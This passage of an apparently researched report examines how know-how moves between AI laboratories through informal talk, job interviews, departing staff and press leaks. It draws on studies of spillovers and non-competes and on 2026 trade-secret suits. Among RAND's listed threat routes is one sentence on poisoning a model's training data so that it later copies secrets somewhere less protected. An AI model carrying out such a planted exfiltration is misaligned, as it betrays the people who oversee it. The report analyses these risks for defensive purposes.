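The weaving example suggests that laboratories become less open as they compete more with each other and less with older ways of doing the same work. The transformer, the 2020 scaling laws and the Chinchilla result were all published, but leading laboratories now keep many of their methods secret. This is consistent with the argument, although concern about misuse could also explain some of the secrecy.

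Traded information may also spread beyond the two firms. Schrader heard of a norm in the steel industry that the recipient should not pass information to a third firm, but should refer that firm to the original source, who could then refuse or ask for a favour in return. A short idea about training can easily spread through a few conversations between AI researchers. The laboratory that found it may then lose its advantage over five rivals, while only one person feels obliged to return the favour.

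That obligation is also owed to the employee rather than the laboratory. By SignalFire's retention figures, about one in three OpenAI recruits leave within two years. If they earned a favour when they joined and collected it after leaving, another employer would benefit.

The firm also bears most of the loss from a leak. Suppose exclusive use of a training method is worth $50 million to a laboratory, and a researcher owns 0.01% of the company. Revealing the method to a rival would reduce the value of the researcher's stake by only about $5,000. A good reputation among people who might later offer the researcher a job could easily be worth more. Von Hippel argues that concern for future jobs may keep engineers loyal, since nobody wants to hire someone with a habit of betraying employers. But this deterrent is weaker when the betrayal happens in a private conversation, which leaves little trace.

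Even a loyal researcher may not know enough to judge what is vital, because ΔR is hard to estimate without knowing what rivals have discovered or what their own company plans to do next. Schrader raised a similar worry about technical managers who did not know their firms' strategies. He also warned that his findings might not apply to industries where people change jobs often, although a pilot study in aerospace had found similar patterns of trading.

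Finally, R and ΔR measure only what the two firms gain or lose. With R = 10 and ΔR = 4, each firm gains 6 by trading instead of keeping quiet, or 12 between them. If the trade also spreads a dangerous capability and causes an expected harm of 20 to other people, the world is worse off by 8. Conversely, an exchange that is unprofitable for the firms may still give their customers cheaper or better products. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the overall value of spreading broad improvements in AI as highly contested.

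Information about hazards is a special case because a firm may gain no advantage by keeping it secret. Von Hippel gives the example of chemical companies that share what they know about the dangers of dioxin. An AI laboratory that discovers a dangerous flaw in a common training method might also gain from warning its rivals, since an accident at one company could damage public trust in all of them.

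## Does social mixing between firms produce more innovation?

Know-how trading can benefit the two firms involved without making their industry more inventive. Many economists think that contact between firms does make industries more inventive, because it produces knowledge spillovers, which are benefits that one organisation gets from another's research without paying for them. Spillovers are hard to measure because conversations leave few records, and the most famous evidence for them is a comparison of two regions.

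### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian argued that informal contact between engineers from different firms helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston, in information technology. According to the summary of her argument in Dahl and Pedersen's *Knowledge Flows through Informal Contacts in Industrial Clusters* (2004), Silicon Valley engineers often met at trade fairs, seminars and social events, and the local culture let them discuss the details of their work. Such contacts were few around Boston, where the culture discouraged them. Atkin, Chen and Popov's *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (2022) quotes Tom Wolfe's description of the bars where semiconductor engineers went after work to "gossip and brag and trade war stories".

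The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two regions, which differed in many other ways, including their laws. California has refused since the nineteenth century to enforce most non-competes, contract terms that stop employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule, which he considered a historical accident, was the real origin of the high staff turnover and open culture that Saxenian described.

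Later research also casts doubt on how different the two cultures were. Pedraza-Fariña (2017), in *Spill Your (Trade) Secrets*, describes a study that used jointly authored patents to map the connections between inventors in each region and found that the two maps looked very similar. In interviews, most inventors in both places favoured open exchange, while managers tended to want more secrecy. Boston has since become a leading centre of biotechnology, which would be surprising if a closed culture had been its main problem.

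Saxenian's account also combines three possible causes of innovation. Silicon Valley firms had loosely organised teams that talked across departments, their engineers talked to people at other firms, and many engineers changed employers. A laboratory can encourage its own teams to talk to each other while discouraging them from talking to outsiders, so it matters which of these causes produces the innovation.

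### Does informal talk lead to inventions?

Inventive people may seek each other out, so a link between sociable engineers and successful firms does not show that talking made the firms successful. To test this, researchers need an event that changes who meets whom for reasons unrelated to how inventive people are. In *Bar Talk*, Andrews (2021) notes that earlier studies of this kind covered only colleagues or people in similar professional settings. He studied informal contact by using the closure of American saloons under alcohol prohibition.

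Before national prohibition, many counties could decide whether to allow saloons, until their state banned alcohol. A state ban closed the saloons in "wet" counties but changed little in counties that were already dry. Andrews compared the number of patents in the two groups before and after each ban. If patents rose by 5% in dry counties and fell by 7% in wet ones, for example, the estimated effect would be a drop of about 12%. He used only counties that had kept the same policy for at least five years, and in his main sample only those whose vote in the state referendum matched that policy. These restrictions make it less likely that a change in local attitudes caused both the ban and the drop in patents.

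Patenting fell by 8 to 18% in the wet counties relative to the dry ones, depending on the sample and the measure. In the main sample, wet counties lost about 3.7 patents a year per million residents, from a starting level of 24. The drop was largest in the first three years, and patenting returned to its earlier trend within four to six years, as people found new places to meet.

Several details suggest that the loss of conversation mattered more than the loss of alcohol. Saloons were almost exclusively for men, and women's patenting did not fall. Patents by people with distinctively Irish or German names, who often drank in saloons, fell by 9%. Patents by groups that mostly drank in private, such as Italians and Scandinavians, fell by only 1.4%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Patenting did not fall more in states that also banned drinking at home than in states that only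 closed the saloons. It fell less in counties with more restaurant workers, and so presumably more other places to talk.

Patents with a single inventor fell about as much as patents with several, so people seem to have lost useful ideas as well as potential partners. When inventors in the wet counties resumed patenting, they worked more with new people and in new technical fields. In a later summary for the Cato Institute, Andrews adds that patenting by people who had held patents before prohibition did not recover within five years, so the counties' recovery must have come largely from other people.

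This is fairly strong evidence that informal talk can lead to inventions, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from contact between firms. Some saloons, with names such as "Mechanics' Exchange", attracted skilled workers from several firms in one industry. Others must have been full of workmates and neighbours. Prohibition could also have reduced patenting by harming local business. Andrews found no sign of this in city directories, but detailed yearly figures for county economies do not exist for the period.

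### Contact between firms

Atkin and colleagues measured contact between firms in Silicon Valley. They used smartphone location data from September 2016 to November 2017 to work out where about 51,500 people worked and where else they went. They counted a meeting whenever workers from two buildings each spent at least ten minutes of the same half hour in the same square, about 150 metres on a side. Two such people might never speak, so this measures how likely they were to run into each other. Atkin and colleagues then checked whether firms whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more in applications filed about six months later.

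They did, but firms may arrange meetings because they already know and admire each other's patents. To deal with this, Atkin and colleagues used the movements of people who worked near the firms. Suppose people who work near Apple and Google tend to go out around Palo Alto, while those who work near Intel go out around San Jose. A cook who works near Apple will then run into a medical engineer who works near Google more often than one who works near Intel. The two have no business reason to meet, so their encounters depend on where the city's homes, roads and restaurants are. The same geography should bring Apple's staff into contact with Google's more often than with Intel's. Atkin and colleagues therefore used the neighbours' encounters to predict how often the firms' staff would meet for reasons unrelated to their patents. They excluded neighbours in industries that cite or supply each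 other, and encounters within five kilometres of either firm.

Atkin and colleagues estimate that removing a quarter of all meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations between its firms by about 8%. If a quarter of office workers stayed at home instead, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by 5.2%. In both cases, citations fall by about a third as much as meetings. The researchers suspect that most useful encounters are between people who already know each other, such as former classmates who meet in a queue for coffee. They also control for job moves between each pair of firms, because people who change jobs take knowledge of their old employer's patents with them.

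The study's main weakness is that more citations between two firms may not mean more innovation. Someone who meets an engineer from one firm might cite that firm's patents instead of another's. Atkin and colleagues cannot rule this out, although applicants have a legal duty to cite any relevant earlier work they know of. A citation also usually refers to a document anyone can read, so the study is better evidence that meetings help engineers discover public work than that meetings spread secrets.

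Dahl and Pedersen studied the content of the conversations more directly. In late 2001 they sent questionnaires to 791 engineers at 19 firms in a wireless communications cluster in northern Denmark, and 346 replied. They asked whether the engineers had informal contacts at other firms in the cluster, and whether they had learned anything from those contacts that was useful in their current job. The table shows the answers as approximate shares of all respondents.

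| What the engineers reported | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| At least one informal contact at another firm | 76% |
| Useful knowledge from such a contact | 30% |
| Useful knowledge that they rated as of medium or high value | Almost 20% |
| Technical knowledge about new products | 9% |

Most of what the engineers learned was general, but about one in eleven had received technical knowledge about new products, which firms probably want to protect. The survey did not cover whether this information was confidential or came from a direct competitor. A comparable survey of mechanical engineers around Brescia, Italy, found less exchange. About 18% had technical discussions with engineers at other firms, and few discussed current projects.

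Among Danish engineers with at least one contact, 66% kept in touch with former colleagues, 50% with classmates and 47% with private friends. More experienced engineers did not report receiving useful knowledge significantly more often, but they valued what they received more highly. Dahl and Pedersen suggest that engineers learn whom to ask as they gain experience.

These answers are probably more candid than answers about giving information away, since receiving a tip is easier to admit. However, they show only that the knowledge was useful to the person who received it. Dahl and Pedersen did not measure whether it led to new products, improved the recipient's firm or harmed the firm it came from. The survey covered only firms whose managers agreed to recommend it, and engineers with many contacts may have been more willing to reply.

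### Movement of staff

Firms can also learn from each other by hiring each other's staff. Among the Danish engineers, 63% of those whose contracts limited their right to work for competitors had an informal contact at another firm, compared with 79% of the rest. But the contracts may not have caused this difference, because firms that use them may also have more secretive managers, for example.

*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) uses a better test. A 1905 Michigan law made non-competes void. In March 1985 the state repealed it, apparently by accident, as part of a general reform of competition law. The legislative analysis ran to more than twenty pages and did not mention non-competes as a reason for the reform. A lawyer practising in Michigan at the time recalled that "we backed our way into it". Employers could now enforce contracts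 that had been void, and inventors had no reason to expect the change.

Marx and colleagues used patent records to track inventors' moves between employers, and compared Michigan with other states that did not enforce non-competes. After Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes, its inventors moved less than inventors in those states. The effect was stronger for people whose skills were specific to their firm and for specialists in narrow technical fields. A general programmer can go to a firm in another industry without breaking a non-compete, but a speech recognition scientist can often use the same skills only at a competitor. Researchers who specialise in training large AI models are in much the same position.

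The Michigan study is about mobility, so it does not show whether the state became less inventive. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023, last revised November 2025) examines changes in the enforceability of non-competes across American states. Reinmuth and Rockall find that stronger enforcement reduces innovation, with a larger effect on the most novel patents and the most innovative firms. Stronger enforcement could also reduce innovation by discouraging people from starting companies, but they find that this alone cannot explain the result. They think reduced flows of knowledge between firms are the likely cause.

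The evidence on non-competes does not fully separate the effect of changing jobs from the effect of social contact. An engineer who changes jobs takes knowledge to the new employer on the first day, and may exchange more with former colleagues for years afterwards. A rule that keeps the engineer from leaving prevents both. The evidence is therefore a weak guide to what would happen if engineers could change jobs freely but stopped talking to people at other firms.

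### A gain for the region and a loss for the firm

Suppose that a discovery is worth 10 to a firm that keeps it secret. If it leaks to four other firms in the region, it is worth 6 to the discoverer and 3 to each of the others. The discoverer loses 4 and the other firms gain 12 in total, so the region gains 8. An economist who looked only at regional totals would count the leak as a success and miss the discoverer's loss.

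Most of the evidence on spillovers concerns total innovation in a region. Andrews counts all the patents in a county, whoever owns them. Atkin and colleagues count citations between firms, which don't measure either firm's profit. Dahl and Pedersen acknowledge that researchers have paid too little attention to the harm a firm can suffer when competitors learn its secrets. A laboratory cannot conclude from any of these studies that it would benefit from letting its staff talk more.

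Firms may all benefit over time if they all share, but each still gains by withholding, as in von Hippel's model. Pedraza-Fariña uses this collective action problem to explain why managers may resist sharing that would help their whole industry, including their own firms. She adds that managers tend to overvalue their own firm's discoveries and to think in the short term. One inventor in the study of Boston and Silicon Valley recalled that management believed it had great secrets to conceal, while "the engineers knew that the value was in collaboration". Engineers may be biased too, though, since a leak does them little harm.

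### The case for letting know-how spread

The standard argument for trade secret law is that without it, firms would spend too much on locks and guards, share information only with their most trusted employees, and invest too little in training people who might leave. Pedraza-Fariña argues that when secrets are hard to keep, firms sometimes instead join a network in which engineers exchange what they know.

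She expects this under two conditions. First, technology must be advancing quickly, with the necessary knowledge spread across many firms, so that no firm can employ every expert it needs. Second, the engineers must belong to a professional community that values openness and reciprocity and has strong local ties, often around a university. Where both conditions hold, she recommends that courts interpret trade secrets narrowly, for example by letting employees freely use what they know about failed experiments.

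Much of her evidence comes from biotechnology. Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area and San Diego became successful clusters with dense local ties between companies, universities and investors. Other places with biotechnology firms, including Houston, Seattle and the New York area, had fewer local ties and did less well. In San Diego, many founders had worked for the same company, Hybritech, and kept collaborating after they left.

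This evidence has some of the same problems as Saxenian's. A region may develop dense ties because its firms are successful and attract partners. Many of the studies also count licences, research contracts and jointly held patents, so their networks include formal agreements as well as informal conversations. Pedraza-Fariña acknowledges that the research suggests, but does not conclusively show, that society would benefit if managers could not block some kinds of informal sharing.

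### Would firms still pay for research?

The most important objection is that firms will invest less in research if they cannot keep the results to themselves. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would earn the firm $150 million if the result stayed secret, but only $60 million if rivals learned it quickly. If the result leaked, the firm would lose $40 million on the project. Picking up $80 million worth of ideas from rivals would not change the decision if the firm would hear those ideas anyway, because it would end up with $80 million if it cancelled the project and $40 million if it went ahead.

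The result changes if rivals share only with those who have something to offer. A firm that cancels the project then receives nothing, while one that carries it out still ends up with $40 million, so the project goes ahead. The reciprocity in von Hippel's account of know-how trading is therefore important, because excluding free riders can preserve some of the incentive to do research that one-sided leaks weaken.

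Pedraza-Fariña answers part of the objection. She cites interviews in biotechnology and information technology suggesting that firms in these networks continue to train their staff. She also notes that some exploratory research earns any single firm so little that firms may do it only if they share the effort. Neither point covers very expensive projects whose results a firm could otherwise exploit alone. Dahl and Pedersen observe that collective invention, in which competitors openly publish their improvements, mainly suits industries where firms spend little on new knowledge. The ironmasters of Cleveland learned from furnaces they would have built anyway, but an AI laboratory may spend many millions on experiments that produce only knowledge.

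Reinmuth and Rockall test this objection more directly, finding that innovation fell when states made non-competes easier to enforce. Supporters of non-competes argue that firms invest more in research when they can keep their staff, and that this outweighs the harm to workers. If that incentive were the stronger force, innovation should have risen. But non-competes are only one of several protections. Firms in states that do not enforce them can still sue over stolen trade secrets, so the finding does not show what would happen if firms could keep no secrets at all.

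### From patents to AI research

None of these studies covers AI researchers, and patents record only part of what an AI laboratory learns. A firm must publish an invention to patent it, but leading laboratories keep many of their training methods secret. Contact between their staff could therefore speed up research considerably without adding any patents or citations.

Patents can also be a misleading measure of innovation in studies of secrecy. A firm that expects its engineers to leave for competitors has more reason to patent an invention, because a patent still protects it once it is no longer secret. Weaker non-competes might therefore increase patents more than inventions, and Reinmuth and Rockall's results would then exaggerate the benefit of mobility. The large effect they find on the most novel patents is some evidence against this, since firms patenting defensively would probably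 add mostly patents on minor inventions.

AI research seems to meet both of Pedraza-Fariña's conditions. It moves quickly, several companies hold different parts of the relevant knowledge, and many researchers come from universities where people expect to publish. But the firms in these studies probably competed less directly than AI laboratories do. Atkin and colleagues' sample includes 18,360 workplaces in many industries, and most pairs of them presumably had little reason to hide anything from each other. Researchers from two leading AI laboratories are likely to be working on the same problems for companies that want the same customers. When they meet, each can learn more from the other than a chip designer could from a maker of medical equipment, and their employers have more to lose.

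The patent studies also don't measure the value of learning about an idea early. A patent application usually becomes public 6 to 18 months after filing. An AI insight that gives a laboratory a lead of three months to a year could lose most of its value in that time. A rival who hears about the insight at a party could start using it months earlier.

Many of the inventors Andrews studied were skilled workers who could probably test an idea they heard in a saloon in a workshop. A researcher who hears a promising idea about training large models may need expensive computing power to test it, so an extra idea may lead to fewer inventions than it did in 1910. But a rival's remark that an approach failed can save a laboratory the cost of trying it, and both laboratories then benefit from an experiment that only one paid for.

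## How does information escape through talk, hiring and departures?

A technique that can be described in a sentence can leave a laboratory without anyone copying a file. A researcher may reveal it while answering a question at a conference or describing past work to a prospective employer, perhaps without either speaker or listener thinking of it as a leak. Most evidence on such leaks comes from expert opinion and a handful of disputes that reached a court or the press.

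### What RAND's experts feared most

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an adversary could obtain an algorithmic insight. They took 38 from RAND's earlier report on model weights and added six that matter mainly for insights. Two of the new routes are elicitation (drawing out sensitive information through seemingly innocent conversation) and the knowledge that former employees take with them. Three involve spying on people at work, from outside the building, with a device hidden inside it, or over someone's shoulder. In the sixth, an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less protected place.

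The twenty experts RAND consulted about insights, ten at the May 2025 workshop and ten remotely, also assessed the routes. The RAND team also interviewed eight experts. The experts marked whether each route was feasible for each of the five levels of adversary, and the team converted the combined answers into scores from 1 to 5. Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence, which means collecting information by influencing people rather than machines, as the highest-priority threat. The experts also judged that even an amateur, the weakest adversary, could exploit former employees.

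These are the panel's opinions about what an attacker could do, not counts of incidents, so an easy route may still be rarely used. Three panel members specialised in human intelligence and only one in AI research, so they were probably better placed to judge how easily a skilled questioner gets an answer than how often researchers tell each other secrets unprompted.

### Casual talk and conference questions

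Much of what a rival would like to know is a plain fact rather than a method, such as which ideas have already failed. People freely say "we tried that and it didn't help" because it sounds modest.

Questions after a conference talk are hard to handle because the speaker has only seconds to decide what to say. If someone asks whether a published method also works in much larger models and the speaker says "I can't talk about that", the audience may conclude that the laboratory has tried it and that the result matters. A refusal reveals nothing only if the speaker would give the same answer when there was nothing to hide.

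Researchers also write for outsiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that drafts of presentations, paper submissions and grant applications may contain unprotected insights. Reviewers see a paper submission months before publication, and in a small field some of them probably work for competitors.

### Elicitation

In elicitation, the person asking hides their purpose. The conversation may otherwise look exactly like ordinary shop talk. It usually starts with something harmless and becomes more specific.

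Suppose Leo meets Nina, who works at a leading laboratory, at a conference dinner. He complains that a published training method keeps failing for him, and she sees no harm in sympathising. He then says nobody seems to have made it work on a very large number of chips. Nina knows her laboratory has, and she may correct him, because experts find it hard to leave a mistake alone, or she may just look doubtful. Leo can now ask about a narrower point, and the next detail seems minor compared with what she has already given away.

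Nina can reveal the secret without stating it. If there are eight plausible ways to make the method work, Leo can identify the right one from three yes-or-no reactions, because each can halve the remaining options. In practice he will misread some reactions and need more, but he can collect them from several people, none of whom will feel that they said much.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give several reasons why AI researchers are receptive to elicitation. Their culture values open discussion. They may not know which technical details their employer considers secret and which it would publish. Conferences and dinners make people less guarded, and AI systems are so complicated that almost any technical question has an innocent explanation. Elicitation can also take place in technical forums and chat groups, where it is harder to tell who is asking.

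The habits that make know-how trading work also make it easier to exploit. Von Hippel's steel engineers judged a caller's expertise by the subtlety of the questions, and a well-prepared intelligence officer could pass that test. Leo could also offer Nina a useful tip first, so that she feels she owes him one in return. Foreign intelligence services have also used romantic relationships to get continuing access to people with secrets. The RAND team thinks the small community of leading AI researchers is vulnerable to this, although it cites a history of espionage rather than a case from AI.

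Most people who ask Nina technical questions are simply curious. A researcher who treated them all as spies would learn very little at conferences.

### Job interviews

A job interview gives the interviewer good reason to ask for detail and the candidate good reason to provide it. Candidates who still work for a competitor have up-to-date knowledge. An employer that interviews 20 engineers for one post hears about the work of all 20, including the 19 it doesn't hire.

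Courts may let employers question new hires a good deal about their past work. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal source code and other secrets. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for the second time. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

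Apple's suit against OpenAI tests the legal limits on what an interviewer can ask a rival's employees. The case concerns consumer hardware, which OpenAI is now developing, having bought io Products, a start-up co-founded by former Apple executives, in 2025. An AI laboratory could question a rival's researchers in job interviews in the same way.

In a complaint filed on July 10, 2026, Apple (2026) accuses Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, of using what he already knew to find out more. Tan had spent 24 years at Apple, most recently as the vice-president in charge of iPhone and Apple Watch product design. Apple alleges that he used an internal codename to ask about the plan for an unannounced product. A candidate who hears the codename may assume that the interviewer already knows the secret. Tan also allegedly told candidates to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell".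 One replied that he hadn't known employees could take parts out of the office.

Apple also claims that Chang Liu, an engineer who joined OpenAI in January 2026, told a former colleague which confidential material to study before her interview, and that Liu kept an Apple laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential files after leaving. According to Apple, Tan and his colleagues also gave recruits an internal document about the security checks Apple carries out when people resign.

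OpenAI denies the allegations. In its August 3 post, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), the company wrote that it neither had nor wanted Apple's trade secrets, and that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. In court it has argued that Apple wants to stop employees from leaving and is presenting "ordinary job interviews as acts of trade secret misappropriation". It also blames Apple for failing to cut off former employees' access to its files, arguing in a filing that Apple "cannot use its own sloppy procedures to blame others for its own mess", as quoted in Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026).

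Judge Edward Davila has not decided whether anyone stole a trade secret, but his early rulings mostly favour Apple. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that an October 13 order requires OpenAI to hand over the guides, scripts and checklists it used to interview Apple staff for its hardware group. The judge also allowed Apple to question Liu, Tan and Liu's former colleague under oath. But he refused, for now, to give Apple all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He said OpenAI's complaint about a competitor searching through its files was "not entirely frivolous".

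The next day the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). The latest ruling, reported on October 28, requires OpenAI to disclose more about its recruitment practices and its employees' use of devices (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026). Apple has since alleged that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets (Dent, *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*, 2026).

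OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Apple. It says an employee who moved from Apple to OpenAI and back sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts, and then presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple replied that it had found no evidence of this, as Claims Journal also reports.

Even if Apple proves everything it alleges, one lawsuit is weak evidence of how often interviews leak secrets. Apple's lawyer told the judge that the problem was "a few bad apples". The case is more useful for showing how hard it is to separate acceptable interview questions from improper ones. An interviewer has to ask what a candidate has worked on, and whether a question goes too far can depend on a single word that normally only two or three people hear.

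### Departing staff

Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that OpenAI's hiring of hundreds of Apple employees is not illegal in California, but that using confidential documents they had taken would be a problem. Departing engineers still remember which experiments failed after they return their laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not recognise what they know as a proprietary insight. Someone who has set up training runs the same way for two years may think that is how people normally do it.

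Rough arithmetic shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that 50 people know a technique, that 15% of them leave each year, and that 60% of those who leave join a competitor, which was the proportion among people leaving Google DeepMind. Each person then has a 9% chance of joining a competitor within a year:

Chance that one person does not do so within three months: 0.91^(1/4) ≈ 0.977

Chance that none of the 50 does: 0.977⁵⁰ ≈ 0.31

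There is therefore a 69% chance that at least one of them will be working for a competitor three months from now. If only ten people know the technique, the chance is about 21%. The calculation assumes that departures are independent, although colleagues often leave together, and someone who joins a competitor may not disclose the technique.

Employees may also keep talking to colleagues who have left. OpenAI published messages in which Apple employees asked Liu for help after his departure. Within a week of his last day, one asked him about a decision on shipping, "even if you don't work here anymore". In February the same colleague asked for "a brief refresh" on a technical point and joked that Liu owed them a beer for not writing it down. In March someone a colleague had added to one of these conversations called it "highly irregular" and asked to leave.

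The messages look like ordinary friendliness between people who had worked together for years, though OpenAI chose which ones to publish, and they do not show whether Liu later downloaded files for himself. The colleagues wanted Apple's own information back and probably did not think of their questions as leaks. But from each question, an employee of a competitor learned what Apple's engineers were working on and what they had forgotten.

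### Work in public places

Researchers also work in cafés, on trains and at conference venues, where strangers can see their screens and hear their calls. A photograph of one slide can capture the settings of a training run.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collect examples of how a determined observer can eavesdrop. One manufacturer sells a directional microphone with an effective range of 150 metres. In 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reconstructed intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a bag of crisps, that vibrated slightly as people talked. None of these examples involves an AI laboratory, and most people who want to know what a researcher is working on would find it easier to sit nearby and listen.

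### Leaks to the press

A leak to the press reaches every competitor at once. The employee responsible often wants the public to know about something, such as a safety concern or an unpopular decision, and may not intend to help a rival.

Meta and OpenAI have both tried to find the people who leaked information. In February 2025, Meta dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and said it expected to dismiss more, The Verge reported. Shortly before, The Verge had obtained an internal memo in which Meta warned staff that it would dismiss leakers.

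Security staff at OpenAI have used a special version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, emails and chat messages, according to a February 2026 report in The Information. When an article about the company appears, the staff give the text to the model, which searches for files or channels that contained the same information and for the people who could read them. If an article contains three facts, from documents that 400, 300 and 200 people could open, perhaps only 30 people could open all three. This narrows the search but does not prove that any of the 30 was the source. The source may be someone else who heard one of the facts over lunch.

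Companies and employees can also disagree about what counts as a leak. The Information reported that OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing what he considered sensitive.

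### How quickly do secrets reach rivals?

The older benchmark is a 1985 study of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found no earlier systematic research on how quickly such information reaches rivals. On average, rivals knew about a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

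AI secrets probably leak faster than the secrets in Mansfield's study, because many can be explained briefly, the field is small, and people who have changed jobs can message their old colleagues every day. At the speed Mansfield found, leaks would hardly matter to AI laboratories, because if a new technique gives a lead of three months to a year, most rivals would catch up before the secret reached them. Nobody appears to have repeated his study for AI.

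Rivals also need time to use what they learn, and they can often copy a product legally without any inside information. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes an earlier study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, in which legal imitation took about 70% as long as the original development and cost about 65% as much. Imitation times varied widely. For about half of the products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop, often because the innovator had know-how that its rivals lacked.

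These figures give a rough idea of what to expect without leaks. If a laboratory spends ten months on a new kind of model and a rival starts work on the day of its release, the rival should need about seven months at the average rate.

Recent gaps in AI are about that long or shorter. In December 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both estimates compare released models, but laboratories often have stronger unreleased ones, so their lead in knowledge may be longer.

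### Why a short gap does not prove leakage

A follower can catch up quickly without learning any secrets. The table lists the main explanations for a short gap and the kind of evidence that would support each.

| Explanation | How it helps the follower | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The leader describes the method in a paper or announcement | The follower's method matches the published one |
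| Independent discovery | Both companies build on the same earlier research | The follower published related work before the leader's release |
| Study of a model's outputs | The follower trains on the leader's answers, or infers from them how the model works | The follower's model repeats the leader's odd phrases and mistakes |
| Hiring | New staff bring skill and experience | Progress speeds up after particular people arrive |
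| Leakage | Someone passes on unpublished details | The follower uses arbitrary details, such as internal names |

Several of these can happen at once, and an outsider can't tell them apart from the length of the gap. Suppose followers would be six months behind without leaks, and leaks reduce this to four. An outsider can observe only the four-month gap. Hiring is especially hard to separate from leakage, because the same engineer may bring both general skill and a former employer's secrets.

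Arbitrary details, such as codenames, are the best evidence of a leak. Two teams may independently find the same way of cleaning training data, but they are very unlikely to give it the same name. If Tan used a current codename in interviews, as Apple alleges, then most likely he remembered it or someone told him.

A long gap does not prove that a laboratory kept its secrets either, because a rival may know how to train a better model but lack the chips to do it.

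### One technique from first use to rivals

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, spread to competing laboratories within months. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics.

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Reuters had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q* that could solve certain mathematical problems, and in July 2024 that the project was now codenamed Strawberry. Competitors could therefore have known roughly what OpenAI was trying to do about ten months before the release. The dates in the next table come from the developers' announcements.

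| Model | Released | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 69 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 |
| xAI Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 165 |

OpenAI itself told rivals part of how o1 worked when it announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model improved with both more training and more time to think. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. The training details were harder to infer. OpenAI also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

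DeepSeek had already been working on something similar. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it published a training method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same problem, each answer earns a reward, and the method compares that reward with those of the other answers:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

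Suppose two of four answers are right and earn 1, while the other two are wrong and earn 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answers a score of +1 and the wrong ones −1, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This formula is short enough to pass on in casual conversation, but DeepSeek had worked it out and published it before OpenAI released anything comparable.

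When DeepSeek released R1, Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is fairly strong evidence of independent discovery, since OpenAI had little to gain from making it. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs that DeepSeek trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from those models. DeepSeek may have both found ideas independently and made some use of OpenAI's outputs.

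DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of how it trained the model. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed within five weeks, so their developers had probably started work long before that account appeared. Conversations and new recruits may have helped any of these companies, but press reports, OpenAI's announcement and earlier research could also explain the timing. If a competitor did learn the basic method from someone inside OpenAI, the advantage it gained lasted at most 14 months, from the first report about Q* to DeepSeek's publication of the method.

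## What do the known cases of alleged or proven theft by staff show?

Most public evidence of theft by AI companies' staff comes from a few court cases. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, but a judge has since overturned half of the verdict and Ding is appealing. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, has accused a departing engineer of taking files, but only in a civil suit. Prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, and he has pleaded not guilty.

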